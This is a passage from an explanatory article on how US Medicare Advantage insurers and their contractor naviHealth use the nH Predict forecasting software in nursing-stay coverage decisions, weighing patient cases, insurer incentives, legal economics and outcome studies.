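# When the buyer of an AI system is not the party bearing its errors: algorithms in health coverage decisions

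## The insurer, its contractor and the patient

Health insurers in the United States use software to predict how much care a patient will need, to sort doctors' requests for care and to speed up refusals. The insurer pays for the software and decides what it is for, and the patient has no say in either. When the software errs towards refusal, the insurer saves money and the patient pays for the care or goes without it. The best-documented examples come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government pays to provide the benefits of Medicare, its insurance programme for people aged 65 and over.

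Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, had a Medicare Advantage plan from an affiliate of the insurer UnitedHealthcare when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that his estate and other patients filed in federal court, his health declined so much in hospital that he entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident. After about a month he began to improve, and on 24 June his orthopaedic doctor took off the splint and cleared him to start physical therapy. The plan paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July, then stopped on the ground that further days were "not medically necessary". Appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for him to stay until he died there in July 2023.

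The insurer accepts the outline of events. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the parent company and two subsidiaries admitted that the plan covered care from 1 to 20 July but not afterwards. They denied the estate's allegation that nobody reviewed the therapist's notes before the refusal, and said they did not know what the family had spent.

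The family's bill is larger than the sum the plan could have owed. Medicare pays for at most 100 days of short-term recovery per spell of illness in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, and does not pay for long-term residence. Both limits are in *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. If the count began on 1 July, the benefit would have run out in early October 2022. So the reviewer's decision affected about 80 days of coverage, worth perhaps $32,000 to $37,000 at the rate the family paid, less any copayment. The family would have had to pay for the rest of the year either way.

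UnitedHealthcare is the buyer, the organisation that pays for the AI system and chooses what it is for. The operator, which runs the system and makes decisions with it, is its sister company naviHealth. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses the records of past patients to estimate how long a new patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that these estimates replaced doctors' judgement, which UnitedHealth denies. Lokken is the affected person, whom the system helps make decisions about. His doctor and therapists could recommend more care but could not require the insurer to pay for it.

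### From hospital to nursing facility

In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and facilities a fee for each service they provide (fee-for-service). A Medicare Advantage plan must cover the same basic services, apart from hospice, but the government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, whatever care that member uses (capitation). MedPAC (2026) counted about 34.9 million members in 2025 and estimated that the government paid their plans $537 billion, excluding drug coverage, or roughly $15,400 per member for the year and $1,300 a month. Within that year, the plan keeps any money it does not spend on care.

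Suppose a woman of 80 in such a plan breaks a hip and has surgery. Before she leaves hospital, the staff recommend a setting for her post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay. If she needs daily nursing or therapy, a skilled nursing facility may suit her. An inpatient rehabilitation facility is more demanding because Medicare typically expects patients there to have three hours of therapy a day, five days a week, supervised by a rehabilitation physician. If she can manage at home, a nurse or therapist can visit her.

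If she were in traditional Medicare, the facility would usually admit her and send the bill, and auditors might check it afterwards. Her plan instead requires prior authorization, which means it must approve care before the care begins. In 2026, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members belong to plans that require it for skilled nursing stays, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. To request approval, the provider sends her records to the plan through an online portal or by fax.

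The plan, or a contractor acting for it, then compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a sample case of this step from a January 2022 naviHealth presentation. While the patient is still in hospital, a care coordinator runs nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. Care coordinators are the contractor's nurses or therapists who follow a patient's case, and may approve care but not deny it. Insurers told the subcommittee that software can only approve requests, and that a physician must make any final denial on medical grounds. The physician who signs the denial is usually a medical director who works for the insurer or the contractor.

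The answer to a coverage request can be yes, no, or care in a cheaper setting. Bent testified to the Senate that a relative was refused the acute rehabilitation his surgeon and physical therapist had prescribed. Someone at naviHealth had read his chart and decided that he could not handle the therapy. The family spent a weekend looking for a nursing facility, the approval process began again, and naviHealth approved a three-day stay.

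Because these approvals are short, the facility has to send fresh notes before the approved days run out, and the plan or its contractor then decides whether to keep paying. This is called continued-stay review, and Lokken's plan stopped paying at this stage. The woman with the broken hip may go through it several times in one recovery. Each time, the facility has to show that she still needs daily skilled care, and the reviewer can end payment before her treatment is finished.

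A refusal at either stage is a decision about payment and does not forbid the care. The patient can appeal, go home, or stay and pay, and a nursing facility may discharge a resident who does not pay.

### Why post-acute care attracts scrutiny

Prices differ far more across the settings than patients do. The table gives average payments in traditional Medicare. KFF took the figures for the three kinds of facility from MedPAC, and the Senate subcommittee's staff calculated the home health figure. Most of the lengths of stay come from MedPAC's *Post-acute care* (2026).

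| Setting | What it provides | Average length | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | Hospital care for patients with several serious conditions | Over 25 days | $43,000 a stay (2023) |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Intensive therapy under a rehabilitation physician | 12.4 days (2024) | $24,000 a stay (2023) |
| Skilled nursing facility | Daily nursing or therapy | 30.7 days (2024) | $16,000 a stay (2023) |
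| Home health | Visits from nurses and therapists | 49.3 days (2023) | About $1,900 for 30 days (2022) |

One stay in inpatient rehabilitation costs more than the government pays a plan for an average member in a year. On these figures, sending a patient home instead of to a nursing facility saves about $14,000, or about $12,000 if the home visits run into a second 30-day period, as they often do. Prices have since risen, and for 2024 MedPAC put the average at $25,300 for a rehabilitation stay and $1,937 for 30 days of home health. Its figure of $20,970 for a nursing stay includes what patients pay themselves, so it is not comparable with the $16,000 in the table.

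These are the government's prices. Medicare Advantage plans negotiate their own, sometimes lower, so the table shows the size of the gaps and not any one insurer's savings. Either way, a plan on a fixed monthly payment gains by choosing a cheaper setting and by shortening nursing stays. According to MedPAC, a plan can also gain from a longer hospital stay, because the patient may then need a cheaper form of post-acute care, or none.

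### Owners, customers and employers

UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, which sells the plans, and naviHealth, which the group bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth is part of Optum, another of the group's businesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's 2026 news report *OIG*. Humana, one of UnitedHealthcare's largest competitors, hired naviHealth in 2017 and kept the contract after the purchase. A UnitedHealth subsidiary could therefore review how long Humana should pay for a member's stay in a nursing facility.

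In June 2024 naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities across 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services. A weakness in naviHealth's methods can therefore affect members of many insurers, including people who chose their plan to avoid UnitedHealthcare.

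naviHealth's customers are the organisations that pay for care. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*, from October 2022, quotes a news release in which the company promised patients more days at home and told "health care providers and health plans" that they could "significantly reduce costs". Both promises can be true of the same patient, but not if the patient isn't ready to go home.

Employer coverage often splits the roles differently. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims out of their own funds and hire an insurance company only to administer the plan by assembling the network of doctors, reviewing requests and processing payments. Workers reasonably take this company for their insurer because its name is on their card. The administrator is usually both the buyer and the operator of the review software, but when it refuses to cover a stay, the immediate saving goes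 to the employer, which may know nothing about the software. The administrator earns fees, and low spending helps it keep the client. Smaller employers more often buy full insurance, where the insurer pays claims from its own funds, much as a Medicare Advantage plan does.

### Two kinds of error

A denial is wrongful when the care meets the coverage rules, and an approval is wrongful when the care does not.

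The patient bears most of the harm from a wrongful denial, which can be physical as well as financial. KFF reports that a first refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many members owe a daily charge for the extra time in hospital. Hospital discharge planners told researchers working for MedPAC that some patients lost so much function while waiting for a plan's decision that they no longer qualified for inpatient rehabilitation, so the delay made the refusal look correct. Wrongful denials are not rare. In 2022 the Inspector General reported on a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, and judged that 13 percent of them met Medicare's rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites the office's projection of 84,812 such requests for the full year.

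The cost of a wrongful approval falls mainly on whoever pays the claims: the insurer under capitation, the employer in a plan it funds itself, and the taxpayer in traditional Medicare. The patient may also lose money in copayments or spend weeks away from home, but seldom has a reason to complain.

Both definitions depend on the rules giving a right answer, but the rules often give only a range. Clinicians can disagree about whether a patient needs a rehabilitation physician or can benefit from intensive therapy. MedPAC's staff, who interviewed discharge planners about this choice, concluded that "no easy algorithm can predict" who needs inpatient rehabilitation. Care can also satisfy the rules but do the patient little good, and a Medicare Advantage plan still has to cover it.

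### The insurers' case for review

Insurers answer that someone has to check, because the facilities have their own incentives. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, and in 2024 its payments gave freestanding facilities a 24 percent margin, so they have little reason to send patients home early. What patients pay also matters. Traditional Medicare charges no copayment for the first 20 days and, in 2026, $217 a day after that. MedPAC found that 3.6 percent of stays in 2023 claims ended on day 20, compared with 2.5 percent on day 19 and 2.6 percent on day 21, a small spike that recovery alone would not produce.

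Official audits also give the insurers some support. The agency that runs Medicare estimated that in 2024 it made improper payments on 17 percent of claims from skilled nursing facilities and 29 percent from inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with 7.7 percent across traditional Medicare. The nursing figure is weak evidence for the insurers because the most common fault was missing paperwork, which does not show that the patient could have gone home. The rehabilitation figure is stronger evidence because the main fault was that the stay was not medically necessary.

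The best evidence on the insurers' side comes from studies of patients who get less post-acute care. Medicare has tested schemes in which groups of doctors and hospitals share the savings if their patients cost less than a target. Those patients had fewer and shorter nursing stays, and MedPAC reports that quality generally held steady or improved. But the clinicians were cutting back care for their own patients, whom they could examine, and a contractor working from a chart would not necessarily cut the same days. Some studies of Medicare Advantage itself, including a comparison of patients with hip fractures, have found equal or better outcomes with less post-acute care. Such research tends to rely on data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

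Trade groups make the argument in broader terms. After the Inspector General's 2026 findings, AHIP, which represents insurers, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, called prior authorization a tool for "safe, appropriate, and affordable care". Variation is a good reason to review requests, but an insurer cannot use it to decide how many wrongful denials to accept for each wrongful approval it prevents. MedPAC cannot yet tell from the evidence whether plans' controls mostly remove waste or withhold needed care.

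## Why a buyer tolerates errors that others pay for

An insurer that refuses a nursing stay keeps the money it would have spent, unless the patient appeals and wins. A short formula puts a value on this. Let C be what the insurer saves if the refusal stands, a the chance that the patient appeals, o the chance that an appeal succeeds, k the insurer's cost of handling an appeal and F the penalties it expects to pay for each refusal. The insurer gives up the saving only when the patient both appeals and wins, which happens with probability a·o, and it pays k whenever there is an appeal. On average, therefore:

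Gain from a refusal = C(1 − a·o) − a·k − F

The formula does not include the patient's harm. If a patient does not appeal, the insurer gains the same amount whether that patient recovers well at home or never walks unaided again.

### What one refusal is worth

Suppose the insurer replaces a nursing stay with care at home and saves $14,000, roughly the difference between their average prices in traditional Medicare. At 19 insurers in June 2024, patients appealed 18 percent of refused nursing admissions and won 95 percent of those appeals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). So a·o is 0.171, and the insurer keeps on average 82.9 percent of the saving, about $11,600, before subtracting k and F. Handling costs are unlikely to erase this gain, because each appeal would have to cost the insurer more than $64,000.

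The number of patients who appeal matters far more than the number who win. The table keeps the saving at $14,000 and varies the appeal rate and the overturn rate. One row uses the overturn rate for long-term care hospitals, where insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed refusals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

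| Case | Appeal rate (a) | Overturn rate (o) | Gain before k and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | $11,600 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 18% | 100% | $11,500 |
| Overturn rate for long-term care hospitals | 18% | 36% | $13,100 |
| Twice as many appeals | 36% | 95% | $9,200 |
| Every patient appeals | 100% | 95% | $700 |

Several of these assumptions are crude, and some understate the gain. Patients who now accept a refusal may have weaker cases, so if everyone appealed, the insurer would probably win more often and keep more than $700. The formula also assumes that a successful appeal costs the insurer the whole saving, but some patients go home before they win, so the insurer can keep part of the money even when it loses. Doctors who expect a refusal may also stop requesting approval, which saves the insurer money and leaves no refusal to appeal.

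Other assumptions overstate it. Many refusals end a stay early instead of preventing it, so they save the cost of a few days, not $14,000. The formula also leaves out what happens after the decision, including later hospital bills and members who leave the plan.

The formula describes an incentive, not a motive. An insurer receives the $11,600 even if its managers believe every refusal is correct.

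### Accuracy and the cutoff

More accurate software would not necessarily change the decisions of an insurer guided by the formula alone. Suppose the software estimates p, the chance that a patient's care meets the coverage rules, and appeals always reach the right answer, so o equals p. Before k and F, the insurer gains $14,000 by refusing a patient who certainly does not qualify and $11,480 by refusing one who certainly does. Both figures are positive, so the insurer would refuse both patients, even knowing that the second qualifies.

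To turn an estimate into a decision, someone must pick a cutoff, the value of p below which the insurer refuses coverage. Suppose the software correctly gives 60 of 100 patients a 90 percent chance of qualifying and the other 40 a 30 percent chance. With a cutoff of 35 percent, the insurer refuses 40 patients, 12 of them wrongly. Raising the cutoff to 95 percent leaves the estimates just as accurate, but the insurer then refuses all 100 patients, 66 of them wrongly.

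The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrongful denial does $40,000 of harm. Leaving appeals aside, someone who weighed that harm against the $14,000 saving would refuse coverage only when p, the probability that the denial is wrongful, was below 35 percent, because 40,000 × p would then be less than 14,000. The buyer chooses the cutoff but does not bear the $40,000 of harm.

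Accuracy does help patients if something else, such as regulators' attention, limits the number of refusals. The insurer then gains $2,520 each time it replaces a wrongful denial with a rightful one, because the rightful one survives an appeal. But if software could accurately predict which patients would appeal, an insurer could direct refusals at the people least likely to do so. With the other figures unchanged, refusing a patient with a 5 percent chance of appealing is worth about $13,300 to the insurer, compared with $7,350 for a patient with a 50 percent chance.

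### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, gives the example of a device that would protect a neighbour from injury. Installing it would be worthwhile for society, but an owner who need not pay for the neighbour's injury will not install it. For an insurer, the equivalent precaution might be having a second physician reread the chart before a refusal goes out. The insurer would have to pay the physician, and then pay for the care whenever the physician finds a mistake.

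In theory the two sides could solve this by bargaining. If the care is worth more to the patient than it costs, the patient could pay for it, regardless of who is required to under the rules. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that this argument requires perfect knowledge and costless negotiation, and that what people will pay depends on how rich they are. A patient with a broken hip who must leave hospital within days is in no position to negotiate, and Lokken's family could buy his care only because they had the money.

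For the real world, Calabresi and Melamed propose putting the cost on the party best placed to weigh it against the benefits. With accidents, that is usually the party that "can most cheaply avoid them", which lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman credits Calabresi's earlier book on accidents with supplying the language lawyers still use to argue about the subject.

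For most wrongful denials, the cheapest cost avoider is the insurer. It holds the records of every request, sets the cutoff and can order a second reading, while the patient sees only one case, usually their first. But when a nursing facility sends incomplete notes, the facility could have prevented the error more cheaply by sending a few more pages. In doubtful cases, Calabresi and Melamed's rule is to charge whoever can most easily get the right party to act. That is again the insurer, because it can write record-keeping standards into its contracts with facilities.

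Their paper describes a liability rule, under which someone may take or destroy another person's entitlement but must pay a value that the state sets. A Medicare Advantage member's entitlement to covered care has weaker protection, because an insurer that wrongly refuses the care does not have to pay even that amount. A successful appeal restores the coverage but does not compensate the patient for lost strength or weeks of waiting.

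Making injurers pay for harm can change both how carefully they act and how much they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates the difference with drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they drive carefully but too much. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they also consider whether each trip is worth it. For an insurer, care is how well it reads each request, and activity is how many requests it reviews. An insurer that owed nothing for errors that remain after a proper reading would have no reason to consider whether it should review nearly every nursing admission. Shavell's results assume that courts cost nothing to use and can always tell who took due care, but neither is true of a dispute about whether a patient needed ten more days of therapy.

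### What the government pays for and cannot see

The government hires the insurer to provide Medicare's benefits, which makes the government a principal and the insurer its agent. The difficulty in such arrangements is moral hazard, which *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) traces to actions that affect the outcome but that the other party cannot observe, and so cannot write into a contract. The government can see how many requests a plan refuses, but it would have to read the charts to learn how many of those patients qualified.

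Prior authorization is a response to moral hazard. Fully insured patients, and the doctors and facilities who treat them, have little reason to turn down care that costs more than it is worth. The insurer checks their requests because it cannot directly observe whether patients need the care. This introduces a hidden action by the insurer, because patients and doctors cannot directly observe how it checks the requests.

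Capitation closely resembles a textbook solution to the incentive problem. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how a principal can in effect rent out a job to an agent who does not mind risk. The agent pays a fixed sum, keeps whatever the work yields and therefore chooses the right amount of effort. But this result depends on the agent bearing all the gains and losses. A Medicare Advantage plan keeps only the money left over, and most of the benefit of a good recovery goes to the patient.

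In his lecture, Holmström also warns against strong financial incentives when the measure that triggers payment is a poor match for the goal. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. He was writing about employees, but the same concern applies to a government contractor whose profit rises with every day of care it avoids.

But the 1979 paper also shows that any extra information about what the agent did, "however imperfect", can make both sides better off if the contract uses it. So the government could improve on paying a flat sum without judging every refusal correctly. Rereading a sample of charts would give it some of the missing information.

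### What holds insurers back

No insurer refuses every request, although the formula alone implies that it should. The 19 insurers that HHS OIG studied refused 12 percent of requests for nursing admission, with individual rates ranging from 0.4 percent to 23 percent. Legal duties and reviewers' professional standards explain some of this restraint. A capitated insurer also has commercial reasons to avoid some wrongful denials.

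A plan bears the cost of a wrong refusal most directly when it pays for a readmission. Suppose a new hospital stay costs the plan $20,000. A refusal that saves $11,600 would have to raise the chance of readmission by 58 percentage points to cancel the gain. That is implausible, because only about a quarter of patients returned to hospital within 100 days in the data that Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*. The margin is smaller when the plan ends a stay early. At roughly $520 a day, five fewer days save about $2,600, which a 13-point rise in the chance of readmission would cancel.

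Readmissions also reflect only the harm that leads to a hospital bill. A patient who can no longer bathe alone costs the plan little if a daughter does the work, and the family or Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pays for long-term residence in a nursing home. Roy and colleagues note that members often switch to traditional Medicare after a health event, and the government, rather than the plan, then pays for their care.

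Members can also leave a plan because they dislike how it treats them. Shavell considered this kind of pressure and concluded that sellers who are not liable to their customers take proper care only if customers know the risk each individual seller presents. If diners know only how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen better cannot charge more for it, so dirty kitchens persist.

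People choosing a Medicare Advantage plan may have heard that plans refuse care, but few can find out how often a particular plan wrongly refuses a nursing stay. Medicare rates plans from one to five stars, but people cannot work out how often this happens from a single score that combines many measures.

Insurers also do not always lose money when a member leaves. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) note in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* that drug insurers may use restrictions to discourage people who take an expensive drug from joining. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays plans more for sicker members, which weakens the motive to deter them but may not remove it.

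### Patients who get less care

The insurers' best answer to the model is that many of the days they refuse would not help patients. Kumar, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*, tested the opposite idea, that Medicare Advantage patients would get less rehabilitation and do worse. They followed 286,850 people who entered a nursing facility after a hip fracture between 2011 and mid-2015. They weighted the Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare groups to match on age, illness and other recorded traits, then compared patients within the same facility.

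The Medicare Advantage patients stayed 5.1 fewer days and had 12 fewer minutes of therapy a day. But their 30-day readmission rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, and the share who went home and stayed there for at least 30 days was 3.2 percentage points higher. Their ability to perform daily activities improved by 0.4 points less on a 28-point scale, where clinicians regard two points as a meaningful change.

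The weighting could correct only for recorded differences. Before weighting, the Medicare Advantage patients were younger and less cognitively impaired, and they may also have been healthier in ways the data missed. Death rates at six months and a year did not differ, which is some reassurance. A more serious limit for studying wrongful denials is that the study included only patients who had already entered a nursing facility. Patients who went home because their plan refused admission would not be in the data.

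Roy and colleagues deal with several of these problems. They studied patients hospitalised in 2015 or 2021, whether or not they went on to a nursing facility, and the 2021 data come from after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. People who choose Medicare Advantage may differ from those who do not, so the researchers used the plans' rapid growth to look for 2021 members who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015 and had probably joined because plans had become more widely available. They then compared the change in this group's outcomes since 2015 with the change among similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

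Nursing stays fell by 6.3 more days in the Medicare Advantage group, from a base of 35.5 days. The readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and mortality within 100 days was 0.3 percentage points lower. More patients also improved at everyday tasks such as dressing and bathing.

Medicare Advantage patients were 0.8 percentage points more likely to enter a nursing facility than comparable patients in traditional Medicare, so the typical saving came from shorter stays. It was smaller than the $14,000 in the example, perhaps $3,300 for 6.3 fewer days at traditional Medicare's prices. These results make it hard to argue that the extra days in traditional Medicare were generally necessary.

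These findings are weaker evidence about the patients whom refusals are most likely to hurt. The researchers excluded anyone who had been in hospital or received post-acute care in the previous 100 days, and anyone who went to inpatient rehabilitation. The matching was also imperfect. In the Medicare Advantage group, 34 percent of the 2015 patients were Black, compared with 13 percent of the 2021 patients, and the share who also had Medicaid fell from 44 to 21 percent. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but gaps that large suggest that the 2015 and 2021 patients differed in other ways too.

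An average can also hide wrongful denials. If they sent one patient in a hundred back to hospital, they would add one percentage point to a plan's readmission rate, but that rate could still be lower than traditional Medicare's if the plan's other patients benefited enough from shorter stays. Neither study identified individual denials, and Roy and colleagues could not tell whether prior authorization, narrower networks of facilities or something else had shortened the stays.

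Results for inpatient rehabilitation have a related weakness. *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020) examined more than a million admissions and found that Medicare Advantage patients were more likely to return to the community, with stays only about 1 percent shorter. But plans screen these admissions closely, and if they approve mainly the patients most likely to recover, those admitted will do well regardless of what happens to the patients turned away.

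Patients' own reports are less favourable to the plans. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) covers 2,357 people who had used post-acute care. Those in Medicare Advantage reported fewer and shorter services, and fewer of them reported that their functioning had improved. The sample is much smaller than those of the other studies, but the larger studies measured daily functioning from assessments that facilities and home health agencies submit, and a patient scored as able to dress alone may still feel far from recovered.

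### What prior authorization does to drug use

The cleanest evidence on prior authorization comes from Medicare's prescription drug coverage, which private insurers provide. The government assigns many low-income members to a random plan if they do not pick one, and plans differ in which drugs they restrict. Brot and colleagues could therefore compare people who needed approval for a given drug with people in the same region and year who did not. About 91 percent stayed in their assigned plan. Patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so price had little effect on the results.

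Restrictions cut use of the affected drugs by 26.9 percent. About half of the deterred patients took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. Using a model of drug demand, the researchers estimated that if the government had banned prior authorization from 2007 to 2015, drug spending would have been $96 (3.6 percent) higher per person per year, while paperwork costs would have been about $10 lower. The effect was somewhat smaller for drugs in the most beneficial classes, which suggests the reviews fell more heavily on less valuable use.

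Insurers had also chosen their targets sensibly, mostly restricting expensive drugs with few suitable patients, which meant that few people had to complete the forms for a drug they would get anyway. Extending the requirement to every drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved in spending.

It is much less clear whether patients were better or worse off. The estimated health effects were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or real benefit. The researchers also used the behaviour of similar people whose prices had changed to estimate what patients would have paid for the drugs they went without. The estimate was about $56 per person per year if the restrictions deterred the patients who valued the drugs least, and $207 if they deterred patients at random.

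These figures do not carry over directly to nursing care. A drug often has a close substitute, and a doctor can answer most of the insurer's questions with a yes or no. The drug insurers in the study also had less reason to hold back than a Medicare Advantage plan, because traditional Medicare paid their members' hospital bills.

They do bear on the argument for abolishing prior authorization. Garden-Monheit and Freer, in *Ban Prior Authorization*, a 2026 report from the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, call the practice a conflict of interest because insurers profit when they deny care. Under the formula, insurers do profit from denials. For these drugs, though, a ban would have added a net $86 per person per year to costs, which is between the $56 and the $207. A ban would be worth its cost if insurers had deterred patients more or less at random, but not if they had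 deterred mainly those with the least to gain.

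## nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

An insurer that wants shorter nursing stays has to decide when to stop paying for each patient. When naviHealth does this work, its staff can see nH Predict's forecast of how long the patient will stay. naviHealth calls the forecast a planning aid, while patients' lawyers and several former employees describe it as a deadline. The software could produce the same forecast in either case, so much of the dispute is about how people used it.

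### The inputs and the six outputs

*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of the pair's investigations for the health news outlet STAT, describes a care coordinator using the software for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The coordinator typed in the diagnoses, then selected from menus how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to reach the toilet. Within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

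The software also uses the patient's age and living situation. MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) describes a printout with three scores, for mobility (such as climbing stairs), daily activities (such as bathing), and memory and communication. The software compares these details with naviHealth's database of past patients. In 2018 the database held 4 million records, the oldest from the mid-1990s. By 2023 Ross and Herman put it at 6 million patients.

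Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, listed the outputs in a sworn declaration. It accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit that Lokken's estate and other patients brought. For each patient, nH Predict estimates:

- how much the patient's abilities may improve in the facility
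- how much help the patient will need from caregivers after leaving
- the risk of a return to hospital
- the length of the stay
- how intensive the therapy will be
- where the patient is likely to go next, judging by where similar patients went

Most of these predictions help a family prepare. Druga's examples are arranging home care, ordering safety devices and planning a move to other accommodation. Several former employees who criticised the company told Ross and Herman that the software had helped them understand what patients would need. The predicted length of stay is different because it translates directly into money, roughly $520 a day at traditional Medicare's prices.

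Druga also swore that the model's data come only from stays in nursing facilities. That limits what the software can reasonably contribute to deciding whether a patient should go to a nursing facility at all, because it has no data on how comparable patients fared after going from hospital straight home or to an inpatient rehabilitation facility. Yet the naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using the software in hospital to find the best placement. UnitedHealthcare later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions.

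### What naviHealth keeps to itself

naviHealth has published no study of how closely the forecasts match what happens to patients, and it does not share its internal tests. When Ross and Herman asked for peer-reviewed work on the accuracy of the discharge dates, the company could not point to any. It has not disclosed exactly where the records come from, which kinds of patients they cover, or how those patients divide by age, race, sex and income. A spokesperson would add only that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, with details of their location and "social vulnerability".

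Patients may not know that a forecast exists. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, often finds the printed forecast only after she files a legal complaint. naviHealth says staff routinely share the findings with doctors and patients, though not necessarily the printout.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, asked the court to order more disclosure. They argued that they needed the development records to learn how the software works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over the data, rules and source code. It argued that the surviving claims concern a contract, so what matters is how staff used the software, and that its training documents already explain the inputs.

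That may be a fair reading of a contract claim, but training documents cannot show how inaccurate the forecasts are. An outsider would need to know the average error, how widely individual errors spread around it, and whether either differs between groups of patients. The spread matters because forecasts that are right on average can still be wrong for every patient.

### Ten patients with the same forecast

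In a hypothetical group of ten patients whom the software treats as alike, the patients need 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 29 days of daily skilled care. The mean is 16.6 days, so if the software forecasts 16.6 days for each of them, its average error is zero, even though no patient needs exactly that long.

The number is useful for planning. Each family learns that two or three weeks is typical and can start looking for a walking frame or a carer. But if the insurer stops paying after day 17, the four patients who need 18, 21, 25 and 29 days lose 1, 4, 8 and 12 days of coverage. The other six have already left, and their shorter stays do not make up for those lost days. The insurer saves about $13,000 by not paying for the 25 days.

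Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, told Ross and Herman that the patients who need the most care lose the most. She added that conditions often change during a stay in ways that nobody can know at admission.

Under Medicare's rule, coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that, in practice, only an inpatient nursing facility can provide, not on how long similar patients stayed. A forecast can suggest when to reassess that need, but the assessment has to be based on the patient's condition.

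Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, faced a cutoff much like the invented one. In June 2019 nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and on day 17 her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walking frame without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate and asserted that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. More than a year later a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. If the judge was right, she needed at least 38 days, more than twice the forecast.

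The Senate hearing record includes a naviHealth document, apparently the same forecast, that projects a stay of 16.6 days for a patient admitted on 3 June 2019. Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a Wisconsin company that had hired naviHealth, so her case is not direct evidence about UnitedHealthcare. It also came almost a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

Two later cases look similar. Dolores Millam broke her leg, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients*, Ken Drost, aged 87, was recovering from hip surgery and needed help to get out of bed.

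| Patient | Insurer | Forecast | When payment stopped | Result of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Walter, 2019 | Security Health Plan | 16.6 days | Day 17 | Judge found over three weeks' care owed |
| Dolores Millam, 2020 | UnitedHealthcare | 15 days | A couple of days after the forecast date | Judge ordered payment in full |
| Ken Drost, 2023 | Security Health Plan | 16 days | Plan sought to stop after 16 days | Plan agreed to pay just before the hearing |

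Lawyers and reporters found these cases because something had gone wrong. Patients whose recovery matched the forecast had no reason to contact them, so the table cannot show how often payment stops on the forecast date.

Payment also did not always stop on the first date naviHealth gave. The company told Gloria Bent that her husband should leave his nursing facility on 4 July 2022, before the facility's staff had evaluated him. It then dropped that date and issued its first denial on 23 July. She won two appeals and lost the third. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

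### Learning from stays that someone else cut short

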